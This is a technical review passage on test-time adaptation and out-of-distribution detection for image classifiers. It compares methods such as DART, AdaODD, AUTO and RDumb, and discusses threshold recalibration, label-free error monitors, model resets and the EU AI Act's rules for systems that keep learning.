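A single unknown prototype works well when the unknowns resemble one another. Lee, Yang and colleagues argue that this is realistic because a car's surroundings limit what it can meet, so it might encounter an unfamiliar vehicle but not a medical scan. AUROC stayed between 91% and 95% when they mixed two sets of unknown images in each batch, but fell to 68.1% when they mixed all five. Mixing the corruptions reduced AUROC much less, to 92.7% when every batch contained all 15.

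### What other moving detectors remember

Zhang and colleagues built AdaODD on the nearest-neighbour detector. It starts with a bank of features from the training images. It measures a new image's average distance to its nearest neighbours in the bank and flags the image if the distance is too large. It then adds the image's features to the bank if the image looks clearly known or clearly unknown.

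Storing unknowns can make later unknowns look familiar, so AdaODD multiplies distances to stored unknowns, by 5 on CIFAR-10. Suppose the detector accepts distances up to 1 and uses only one neighbour. It flags a deer at distance 1.41 from the nearest training image. If the bank already holds another deer at distance 0.71, then without the multiplier the detector would accept the new one. Multiplying by 5 raises that distance to about 3.5, so the detector still flags the new deer. But if all of an image's neighbours are almost identical frames of the same deer, their average distance is so close to zero that the detector accepts the image even after multiplying by 5.

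On ImageNet, AdaODD had an average FPR95 of 16.0%, compared with 54.0% for the nearest-neighbour detector. The streams in the main tests contained only unknown images, so a detector could score well by learning to flag everything. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by retesting AdaODD on the known images afterwards, and found that the share it wrongly flagged had risen from 5.0% to 6.9%. In a further test, they shuffled CIFAR-10 images into the stream, and FPR95 hardly changed.

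RTL and OODD, which Lee, Yang and colleagues compared with DART, also leave the classifier unchanged. RTL fits a linear relation between the images' features and an existing detector's scores, then uses it to correct those scores. OODD keeps a dictionary of features from suspected unknowns, which it updates as images arrive, and a fixed dictionary of known features from training.

The table compares the four methods. The storage figures are for ImageNet with ResNet-50, and AdaODD's figure is the size of its initial bank. The AUROC figures come from Lee, Yang and colleagues, who did not test AdaODD.

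| Detector | Keeps from the stream | Keeps from training | Storage | Corrupted ImageNet, RegNetY | Corrupted CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART | Two averages per layer | Nothing | 0.04 MB | 89.0% | 77.7% |
| RTL | A fitted linear relation | Nothing | 17 MB | 78.3% | 62.3% |
| OODD | Features of suspected unknowns | Half the training features | 5.3 GB | 73.7% | 83.6% |
| AdaODD | Features of clear knowns and unknowns | All the training features | 10.5 GB | – | – |

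OODD beat DART on CIFAR-100 but trailed it by 15 points on ImageNet, possibly because OODD's dictionary is fixed. The fixed detectors that rely on training statistics also did worst on ImageNet. Avoiding training data doesn't guarantee good detection either, since RTL, which uses none, barely improved on the maximum softmax probability for CIFAR-100 (61.6%).

Zhang and colleagues also tested AdaODD under domain shift, but only by adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10. The share of unknowns it accepted hardly changed. They did not report how often it flagged noisy images of known classes as unknown, which is the error a bank of clean training features would be most likely to cause.

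The same approach works with a vision-language model. AdaND (2025) trains a separate noise detector and keeps the vision-language model frozen. DART, attached to a frozen CLIP model, reached an AUROC of 96.3% on corrupted ImageNet, compared with 84.2% for the best of four detectors designed for such models.

The kind of unknown input may also change during deployment, and TINS (2026) includes tests on such sequences. AdaODD's FPR95 on textures improved from 15.8% when textures came first to 3.8% when they came after three other sets of unknowns. DART's AUROC fluctuated only modestly when the unknowns changed abruptly.

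### Changing the network to improve detection

Other methods do update the network, but in ways meant to make unknowns easier to flag. *AUTO* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) takes this furthest. It treats an image as unknown if its top softmax probability falls well below the average for training images, then updates the last block of the network so that the model spreads its probability more evenly over the classes for that image. As confidence in unknowns falls, the cut-off falls too.

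AUTO has two safeguards against forgetting. A memory holds one known image per class, and the model trains on these images at every update. New images that the model classifies confidently replace the old ones. Training also penalises the model when its label for an image differs from that of a frozen copy of the original model. The table shows what each part contributed for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, when half the images in the stream were unknown.

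| What the model learns from | AUROC | Known-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no updates) | 74.3% | 77.5% |
| Suspected unknowns | 79.4% | 65.9% |
| Suspected unknowns and memory | 97.1% | 77.6% |
| Suspected unknowns, memory and penalty | 97.4% | 77.9% |

Nearly all the benefit came from the memory. Learning from suspected unknowns alone lowered accuracy by almost 12 points and improved detection only slightly. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the full method raised AUROC from 82.8% to 96.6% but lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 73.4%.

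These images were not corrupted, and AUTO's filter could do harm on foggy ones. The CIFAR-100 model's average confidence on its training images was 99.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If the model classified a foggy image of a car with 65% confidence, that would be more than 30 standard deviations below the average. AUTO would very probably treat the car as unknown, at least early in the stream, and train the model to be less sure of it.

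ATTA, by Gao, Yan and He, labels street scenes pixel by pixel. It processes each image in two stages, first checking for a change of domain and then looking for unknowns.

The first stage compares the means and spreads in the image's normalisation layers with those from training and converts the difference into a probability P that the domain has changed. Each layer then uses the mean P μ_image + (1 − P) μ_training and blends the variances in the same way. On a clear day P is low and the network stays close to its training statistics, whereas in smog it gives more weight to the image's statistics.

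In the second stage, ATTA fits two bell curves to the pixels' OOD scores and uses them to estimate how likely each pixel is to be unknown. It leaves out uncertain pixels and takes one training step on the rest, with "unknown" as an extra class. This step makes the model more confident that the likely unknown pixels are unknown, whereas Tent would make it more confident that they belong to a known class. The network returns to its original weights before the next image, so mistakes cannot build up.

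On the scenes with added smog, colour shifts and blur, ATTA raised PEBAL's AUROC from 67.6% to 99.2%. Using statistics from the image alone brought PEBAL to 99.0%, and Tent did almost as well, so most of this recovery did not require ATTA. An unknown object usually covers a small part of a street scene, which may be why it did not distort the statistics much. ATTA's advantage was clearer on the unaltered scenes, where FPR95 was 1.5% for PEBAL alone, 4.1% with Tent and 1.2% with ATTA.

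Gao, Yan and He chose ATTA's settings using the altered scenes, so the results there may be optimistic. On 60 internet photographs of road hazards, which they did not use to choose the settings, ATTA raised PEBAL's AUROC from 87.6% to 92.1%. The blended statistics alone raised it to 90.8%, and the training step alone raised it to 88.7%.

*Meta OOD Learning For Continuously Adaptive OOD Detection* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) is an early statement of the general problem. In its setting, the distributions of known and unknown inputs both drift slightly at each step, and these shifts can add up to a large change. The detector has to adapt using only a few new images at a time.

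MOL prepares the network for drift during training. It repeatedly simulates a drifting sequence, adapts a small part of the network at each step, and then adjusts the remaining layers so that the next adaptation will need only a few updates. Since the training data contains no unknowns, MOL creates artificial ones by sampling feature vectors from the edges of the known classes. After deployment, only the small part of the network changes.

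At each step, MOL reuses the labelled training data and adapts to 100 unlabelled images, which it assumes are all from known classes. Most deployed systems cannot meet that assumption. Someone would have to remove images of unknown classes, such as deer, from the stream before the detector could learn to recognise deer in the new conditions.

### When the detector learns the wrong split

Zhang and colleagues showed that a detector can fail badly when it relies on its own guesses. They tested a variant of AdaODD that compares an image's distances to known and unknown neighbours. When they supplied a tenth of the test set in advance as true unknowns, its AUROC was 99.8%. When it had to collect suspected unknowns from the stream, its AUROC was 1.8%, meaning it ranked almost every pair of known and unknown images the wrong way round. They attribute this to the store of suspected unknowns being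 empty at the start and to the errors that entered it later. AdaODD avoids this comparison.

DART's near-total reversal, when known images were heavily corrupted and unknown ones less so, had a similar cause. Lee, Yang and colleagues suspect that the heavy corruption made the model less confident about known images than about unknown ones. The check for swapped prototypes could not help, because it also relies on softmax confidence. When known and unknown images had different corruptions of equal severity, AUROC stayed above 90% for every combination they tried.

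The reversal limits what an adaptive detector can achieve without labels. It can find two groups of images in the stream, but it needs other information to tell which group is known. DART uses the frozen classifier's confidence, which fog can make unreliable. AdaODD and OODD use stored training features, which can also mislead a detector when the domain changes.

### When unknowns are rare

Otsu's method always returns two groups, so if a batch of 200 images contains two deer, the cut-off may separate clear pictures of cars from blurred ones and place the "unknown" prototype among the cars. Lee, Yang and colleagues tested ResNet-50 with different shares of unknown images, using ImageNet for the known images and iNaturalist for the unknown ones. They then repeated the hardest cases with slower-moving prototypes and five balanced batches at the start.

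| Unknown share | AUROC, standard DART | AUROC, balanced start |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84.7% | – |
| 50% | 96.5% | – |
| 20% | 93.9% | – |
| 10% | 70.3% | 96.2% |
| 5% | – | 95.3% |
| 1% | – | 89.2% |

A balanced start almost removes the problem, but an operator may be unable to arrange one. Five balanced batches of 200 contain 500 unknown images. If unknowns make up 1% of the stream, about 50,000 images would have to arrive to include that many, and the unknowns wouldn't be labeled. The test shows that DART can keep a good direction when unknowns are scarce, but it doesn't show that DART can find one under those conditions.

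DART has the same difficulty when images arrive one at a time, because a single image cannot form two groups. Lee, Yang and colleagues started it with a small balanced set, then updated only the nearer prototype after each image. When the unknowns were photographs of places, AUROC was 51.8% with 10 starting images and 76.1% with 200, compared with 96.3% for ordinary batches. With 200 starting images, AUROC on the other four sets of unknowns was much closer to their batch results.

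AUTO, which learns directly from suspected unknowns, also needs a steady supply of them. When half the stream was unknown, its FPR95 was 19.1% for textures and 47.5% for places. When only 10% was unknown, those figures rose to 44.9% and 77.8%. Without any updates they were 78.6% and 81.5%, so AUTO lost most of its benefit for places when only 10% of the stream was unknown.

Zhang and colleagues did not test AdaODD with rare unknowns. It should cope with them better than DART in one respect, because it does not have to split each batch. If no unknowns arrive, AdaODD still has its original nearest-neighbour detector, plus any known images it wrongly stored as unknown.

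### The classifier still mislabels foggy cars

If the classifier's weights and normalisation statistics stay fixed, adapting the detector does not change the classifier's labels. With a perfect detector attached, Li and Shelhamer's unadapted ResNet-50 would accept every corrupted ImageNet image from a known class but mislabel about four in five of them. Lee, Yang and colleagues report detection results but not classification accuracy, and they treat adapting the classifier as a separate task.

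Wu, Lu and colleagues measured both. The table shows their results on corrupted CIFAR-10, averaged over two sets of unknowns with the same corruptions. All three rows use the energy score.

| Method | AUROC | Known-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 57.1% | 38.5% |
| Simple fine-tuning | 62.9% | 52.9% |
| MOL | 70.6% | 64.1% |

Adapting the classifier improved both classification accuracy and detection here, partly because the adaptation images contained no unknowns. MOL still involved a trade-off between the two. In a test on rotated digits, introducing the invented unknowns four-fifths of the way through training instead of a third raised accuracy from 28.7% to 35.9% but lowered AUROC from 99.7% to 95.3%.

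An operator could instead let both the detector and the classifier adapt. DART's prototypes follow the features regardless of why they drift, so in principle they could track drift caused by updates to the network as well as by fog. But entropy minimisation makes a model more confident about unknowns, and DART depends on softmax confidence to tell which group is known and which is unknown. Lee, Yang and colleagues tested DART only on frozen networks.

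## How can an operator keep the alarm threshold valid and notice failure?

An adapting model can keep ranking inputs correctly while its threshold stops working. Suppose a classifier has two classes and its detector accepts an input if the top class has at least 90% confidence. The top logit must then exceed the other by at least 2.20, the natural logarithm of 9. If updates double every gap between logits, the ranking of inputs stays the same, and so does AUROC. But an input with an original gap of 1.10, or 75% confidence, now passes. An unknown input to which the source model gave 80% confidence now gets 94%, so the detector accepts it. Raising the threshold to 98.8% would restore the old decisions, but the operator would have to know that the gaps had doubled.

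A method can rank unknown images above known ones fairly well and still flag few of them. On CIFAR-10-C with house numbers as the unknowns, SAR had an AUROC of 80.9%, but its own entropy cut-off rejected only 9% of the unknowns. Li and Shelhamer found that the best cut-off for the adapted model rejected 78.5% of them, though it also reduced the share of known images accepted and labelled correctly from 81.9% to 66.1%. Drift may explain only part of the difference, because SAR's cut-off is meant to select images for learning, not to raise alarms.

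Li and Shelhamer got the same best cut-offs from tuning on four other corruptions as from tuning on the 15 in the test. An operator could therefore try tuning the threshold in advance on simulated bad weather. This requires labelled images of known classes and a stand-in set of unknowns, which may not resemble the real unknowns.

### Stored features go out of date

A new threshold may not be enough for detectors that store class means or a bank of training features. Suppose a detector scales feature vectors to length 1, and an update rotates every new vector by 30 degrees in the same plane while the stored vectors stay the same. A car identical to a training image moves from distance 0 to distance 0.52 from its stored vector. A deer whose vector was 30 degrees from the car's, in the direction opposite to the rotation, now lands exactly on the stored car vector. The detector now ranks the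 deer as more familiar than the car, so no threshold can flag the deer and accept the car.

The operator can replace the detector's stored features by passing saved training images through the adapted model. For the CIFAR-10 nearest-neighbour detector, this would mean processing 50,000 images after every update. A small sample may be enough to re-estimate class means, but it would be a poor substitute for the full set of stored features.

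### Recalibrating on saved images

The operator can recalibrate the threshold in a similar way, by passing saved known-class images through the adapted model after each update and choosing a new threshold τ_n that flags 5% of them. In the earlier notation, this sets F(K₀, θ_n, τ_n) to 5%, but the false-alarm rate in deployment is F(K_i, θ_n, τ_n). Recalibration corrects for the new weights θ_n but not for the new domain K_i.

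In the Gaussian example, the combination of fog and an update that stretched the features raised the false-alarm rate to 39.0%. Recalibrating on the saved clear-day images corrects for the stretch by raising the cut-off from 1.96 to 2.94. This lowers the false-alarm rate to 17.0%, the same rate that fog alone would have caused.

Recalibration can do harm even when adaptation succeeds. Suppose fog adds 1 to every value and the update learns to subtract it. Foggy cars then return to mean 0, and the original cut-off gives 5% false alarms. But the update also subtracts 1 from the saved clear-day images, so recalibration raises the cut-off to about 2.65 to accept 95% of them. If foggy deer have mean 3 and standard deviation 1 after the update, the detector now flags 64% of them, down from 85% with the original cut-off.

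Batch statistics add another difficulty. If the saved images form their own batch, the network normalises them with clear-day statistics but normalises the live images with foggy-day statistics. Mixing the saved images into the live batch would change the statistics for both.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods use saved scores to set a threshold with a guaranteed limit on the average false-alarm rate. With 999 saved known-class images and a 5% limit, the operator sorts their OOD scores from lowest to highest and uses the 950th as the threshold. A new known-class image then has at most a 5% chance of scoring above it. This holds for any model and any score, however poor. The 5% limit applies to the average over possible sets of saved images, and it does not limit how many unknowns the detector will miss.

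The guarantee assumes the saved images and the new one are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of their scores is equally likely. Fog breaks this assumption. Adaptation also breaks it if the saved scores come from the source model and the new score from an adapted one.

Recomputing the saved scores with the adapted model restores exchangeability if the saved and new images come from the same domain, the images are independent, and the model predicts before it learns from the new image. If the model learns from the new image first, the weights depend on that image but not on the saved ones, so the guarantee no longer applies.

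Weighting the saved scores can correct for some changes in the stream. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024) suggest this in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* for streams whose mix of classes changes, weighting each class by how much more common it has become. Those weights are hard to estimate without labels, especially if the images' appearance also changes.

### Monitoring the error rate without labels

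If an operator cannot keep the threshold exactly right, a monitor might still show when the model needs attention. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents one for models that update themselves. It warns about the whole model rather than flagging a single image.

The monitor tracks the running risk of a sequence of models. If p_k is the model after k updates and R_k(p_k) its error rate on the inputs arriving at step k, the running risk after t steps is

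R̄_t = (1/t) Σ R_k(p_k), summed over k = 1 to t

The operator wants a warning if this average exceeds the source model's error rate on training conditions by more than a chosen tolerance, such as five percentage points.

The true error rate is unknown without labels, so the monitor counts uncertain predictions instead. A prediction counts as uncertain if one minus its top probability exceeds a cut-off λ_k. Some uncertain predictions are right, and some confident ones are wrong, so

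error rate = share uncertain − share uncertain but right + share confident but wrong

Schirmer and colleagues assume that, averaged over the stream, the share of uncertain but right predictions is no larger than its value in the source data plus the stream's share of confident but wrong predictions. It follows that

R̄_t ≥ average share uncertain in the stream − share uncertain but right in the source data

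Suppose the model is uncertain about 34% of the stream, and 6% of source inputs get predictions that are uncertain but correct. The running error rate is then at least 28%. If the source model's error rate was 15% and the tolerance is five points, the limit is 20%, so the monitor should issue a warning. In practice, the monitor also subtracts an allowance for sampling error from the 28%, and this allowance shrinks as data accumulate.

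The cut-off λ_k has to change with the model, because Tent steadily reduces uncertainty. After every update, the monitor runs 1,000 labelled source images through the new model and picks the cut-off that best separates right predictions from wrong ones. With batches of 32, it processes about 31 source images for every new one. Using only 100 source images made little difference, apart from a slight delay when corruption increased gradually.

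If the assumption holds, the probability that the monitor ever issues a needless warning stays below a chosen limit, which was 20% in the experiments. The limit covers the whole stream, so checking after every batch does not push the probability above it. But the monitor is not guaranteed to detect a failure, and checking the assumption requires labels from the stream.

Averaging over the whole past also slows the response. Suppose a model's error rate is 15% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 60%. Its running risk takes another 125 steps to pass 20%. If the jump came after 10,000 steps at 15%, it would take 1,250.

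### Did the monitor work?

Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor with the adaptation methods Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT. They used ImageNet with and without Gaussian noise, satellite photographs from later years than the training set, and American school portraits classified by gender. The portrait model was trained on portraits through 1969 and tested on those from 1970 onward.

The monitor gave no warning on clean ImageNet or on the satellite photographs, where errors increased but remained within the limit. With the strongest noise, it issued a warning in fewer than 25 steps for every adaptation method. It also detected the excess errors on the portraits. The assumption held for most steps in the adapting models, with small violations early in some streams.

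Uncertainty worked poorly for methods that adapt only the last layer, and the monitor did not warn under severe noise. Using the distance to the nearest class prototype instead gave a tighter bound. The energy score, which is popular for detecting unknown classes, gave looser bounds than uncertainty. Schirmer and colleagues attribute this to a difference in purpose, since the monitor has to separate right labels from wrong ones.

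None of these streams contained unknown classes. Any label the model gives to an input from an unknown class counts as an error. Such inputs would push the monitor towards a warning if the model was uncertain about them, even if the model still handled known classes well. The monitor would not count the errors the model made confidently on these inputs.

Overconfidence causes the same problem for known classes. Suppose a model is wrong on 40% of inputs but uncertain about only 10%, and the source share of uncertain but right predictions is 6%. The lower bound on the error rate is then 10% − 6% = 4%, so the monitor raises no alarm. Confident errors make the assumption easier to satisfy, so overconfidence doesn't break the guarantee against needless warnings, but it can make the monitor useless.

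The monitor did catch a complete collapse. Schirmer and colleagues gave Tent a very high learning rate on mildly noisy images, and the model soon assigned every image to one class. The monitor issued a warning shortly afterwards, probably because its cut-off was recalibrated on the saved images. A collapsed model mislabels nearly all of those images too, so the best cut-off treats almost every prediction as uncertain, however confident the model is. If the model were overconfident only about foggy cars or deer, its results on the saved clear-day images would look normal and the cut-off would not adjust.

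### A few true labels

Labelling a small part of the stream removes the need for an assumption that the operator cannot check. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many guesses from a second model. In its simplest form, the estimate is

error rate ≈ apparent error on unlabelled inputs + (true error − apparent error) on labelled inputs

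where "apparent" means judged by the second model's labels. If the second model suggests an error rate of 12% on the unlabelled inputs, but 13% on labelled inputs where the true rate is 20%, the estimate is 19%. The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor, although a better one gives earlier warnings.

In the main image test, each step supplied one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones, and noise gradually increased. The running error rate passed its limit at step 600. The combined method issued a warning at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for a monitor that used only the labelled images. Schirmer and colleagues' label-free monitor never issued one. This case was difficult for it because the deployed model was fixed, so its cut-off didn't change. In the earlier experiments, the assumption also failed persistently for a fixed model under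 strong noise.

The gain over labels alone was modest. Zhang, Cai and colleagues leave the study of adapting models to future work, but the correction should also apply to them if each model is fixed before it sees the images used to evaluate it.

Human labels could also reveal missed unknowns, which neither study measured. A labeller can mark an image as "none of these classes", so the operator could monitor wrong flags instead of wrong labels. This would be slow when unknowns are rare. If 1% of the stream is unknown and a person labels one image per step, they would label an unknown only about once every 100 steps.

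### Betting on the model's entropy

Bar and colleagues' monitor needs no labels. Before deployment, it records the entropy of the source model's predictions on held-out source images. During deployment, it converts the adapted model's entropy on each new input into a rank u between 0 and 1, where 0.9 means the entropy is higher than 90% of the source values. If nothing has changed, the ranks are spread evenly and average 0.5.

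The monitor then bets imaginary money that the ranks have shifted. It starts with 1 unit, and each input changes its wealth S according to

S_new = S_old × (1 + ε(u − 0.5))

The monitor sets the stake ε, between −2 and 2, from earlier inputs only. With a stake of 1, an input at rank 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and 14 such inputs in a row raise it above 100. If the ranks are independent and evenly spread, the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. On ImageNet images with the mildest change in brightness, the wealth reached about 10^200 with an unadapted model.

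Bar and colleagues use the same calculation to adapt the model. Their method, POEM, updates the normalisation layers so that the entropies match those of the source model, rather than minimising them. On ImageNet-C, with one corruption at a time, a vision transformer reached 67.4% accuracy with POEM, against 64.1% with EATA, 62.2% with Tent and 51.7% without adaptation. On clean images, POEM changed the model very little, whereas the other methods made its confidence less reliable.

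But once POEM has matched the entropies, they are weak evidence that the model is working. In the brightness test, the wealth levelled off as the model adapted. Bar and colleagues take this as a sign of success, but a model could produce the right range of entropies and still assign the wrong labels. Their tests also included only known classes. In a stream with many deer, an unknown class, matching entropies could make the model as confident about deer as it once was about cars.

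Entropy can also change for harmless reasons. A stream with more of an easy class has lower entropy even if the model works perfectly. Bar and colleagues acknowledge that this could trigger unnecessary adaptation. Schirmer and colleagues make a similar objection and designed their monitor to test for a rise in errors instead.

### Resetting the model

An operator can also limit the damage without detecting it, by resetting the model at regular intervals. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested this in *RDumb* on gradually changing streams of 7.5 million images. At medium difficulty, a ResNet-50 averaged 17.3% accuracy without adaptation, 1.4% with Tent and 38.9% with RDumb, which resets every 1,000 steps. RDumb uses EATA's update without the penalty for moving away from the source weights, and the same update averaged 1.1% without resets.

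Accuracy drops after each reset, but resets lower overall accuracy only slightly because the model adapts quickly. On each corruption that Press and colleagues used for tuning, accuracy peaked after about 200 steps of adaptation and then slowly declined. Accuracy was similar with resets every 1,000 steps (46.7%) and every 2,000 steps (46.4%), but fell to 42.1% with resets every 125 steps. However, *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that one interval is unlikely to suit every case.

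*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model only when something seems to have changed. One version tracks the moving average and standard deviation of entropy, and resets when a new value is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the average. Another does the same with KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities have moved from a reference. The table gives accuracy on medium-difficulty streams of a million images.

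| Images before each small change in corruption | No adaptation | RDumb | Reset on entropy | Reset on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.8% | 37.4% | 43.1% | 42.7% |
| 2,000 | 17.2% | 42.7% | 44.3% | 43.5% |
| 5,000 | 17.5% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 45.0% |

The advantage was large when conditions changed quickly and almost disappeared when they changed slowly. Moving the weights only partway back gave no average gain over RDumb. The trigger also needs tuning, since accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.8% when Mishra raised the trigger from 2.5 to 3 standard deviations.

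A slow collapse could escape this kind of trigger, because the moving average follows the falling entropy. Monitoring the size of the weights would not help, because Press and colleagues found that the weights grew sharply only after accuracy had collapsed. A herd of deer could also raise entropy enough to trigger an unnecessary reset. Neither study included unknown classes.

A reset makes the detector's original threshold fit the weights again, though not the domain. The threshold can still drift a long way between resets. In the Gaussian example, it did so after 41 small updates, and RDumb allows 1,000 updates between resets.

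### Keeping a frozen copy

An operator can keep what the adapted model has learned and run a frozen copy of the source model beside it. The adapted model supplies the labels, and the frozen copy supplies the OOD scores. If the copy also keeps its original normalisation statistics, updates cannot move the threshold and earlier inputs cannot influence later flags. This requires a second pass through a network for every image.

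In Yang, Chen and Huang's continual ImageNet-C test, taking labels from ViDA and detection scores from the source model would have kept ViDA's accuracy gain and avoided its 20-point loss of AUROC. The same split would have made detection worse with DOCO, whose adapted model was a better detector than the source model. A frozen model is also still vulnerable to corruptions such as fog, and Li and Shelhamer's unadapted ResNet-50 did worse than chance on corrupted ImageNet.

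The operator can also look for failure by comparing the adapted model with the frozen copy, but disagreement between them is ambiguous because successful adaptation also changes many predicted labels, as it did in Tent's CIFAR-10-C test. The operator can check more clearly by running both on labelled clear-day images. If the adapted model mislabels many that the frozen copy gets right, it has forgotten its training or collapsed, and the operator has good reason to reset it. This check would miss errors that occur only in fog.

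### The EU rule for systems that keep learning

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible means. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and must take suitable measures to address any such feedback loops. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes a feedback loop as a model's outputs changing the data it later receives. Test-time adaptation changes the weights instead, so it is unclear whether the feedback rule covers it, but the general duty of resilience applies either way. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the requirements for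 high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The deadline for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law is August 2028.
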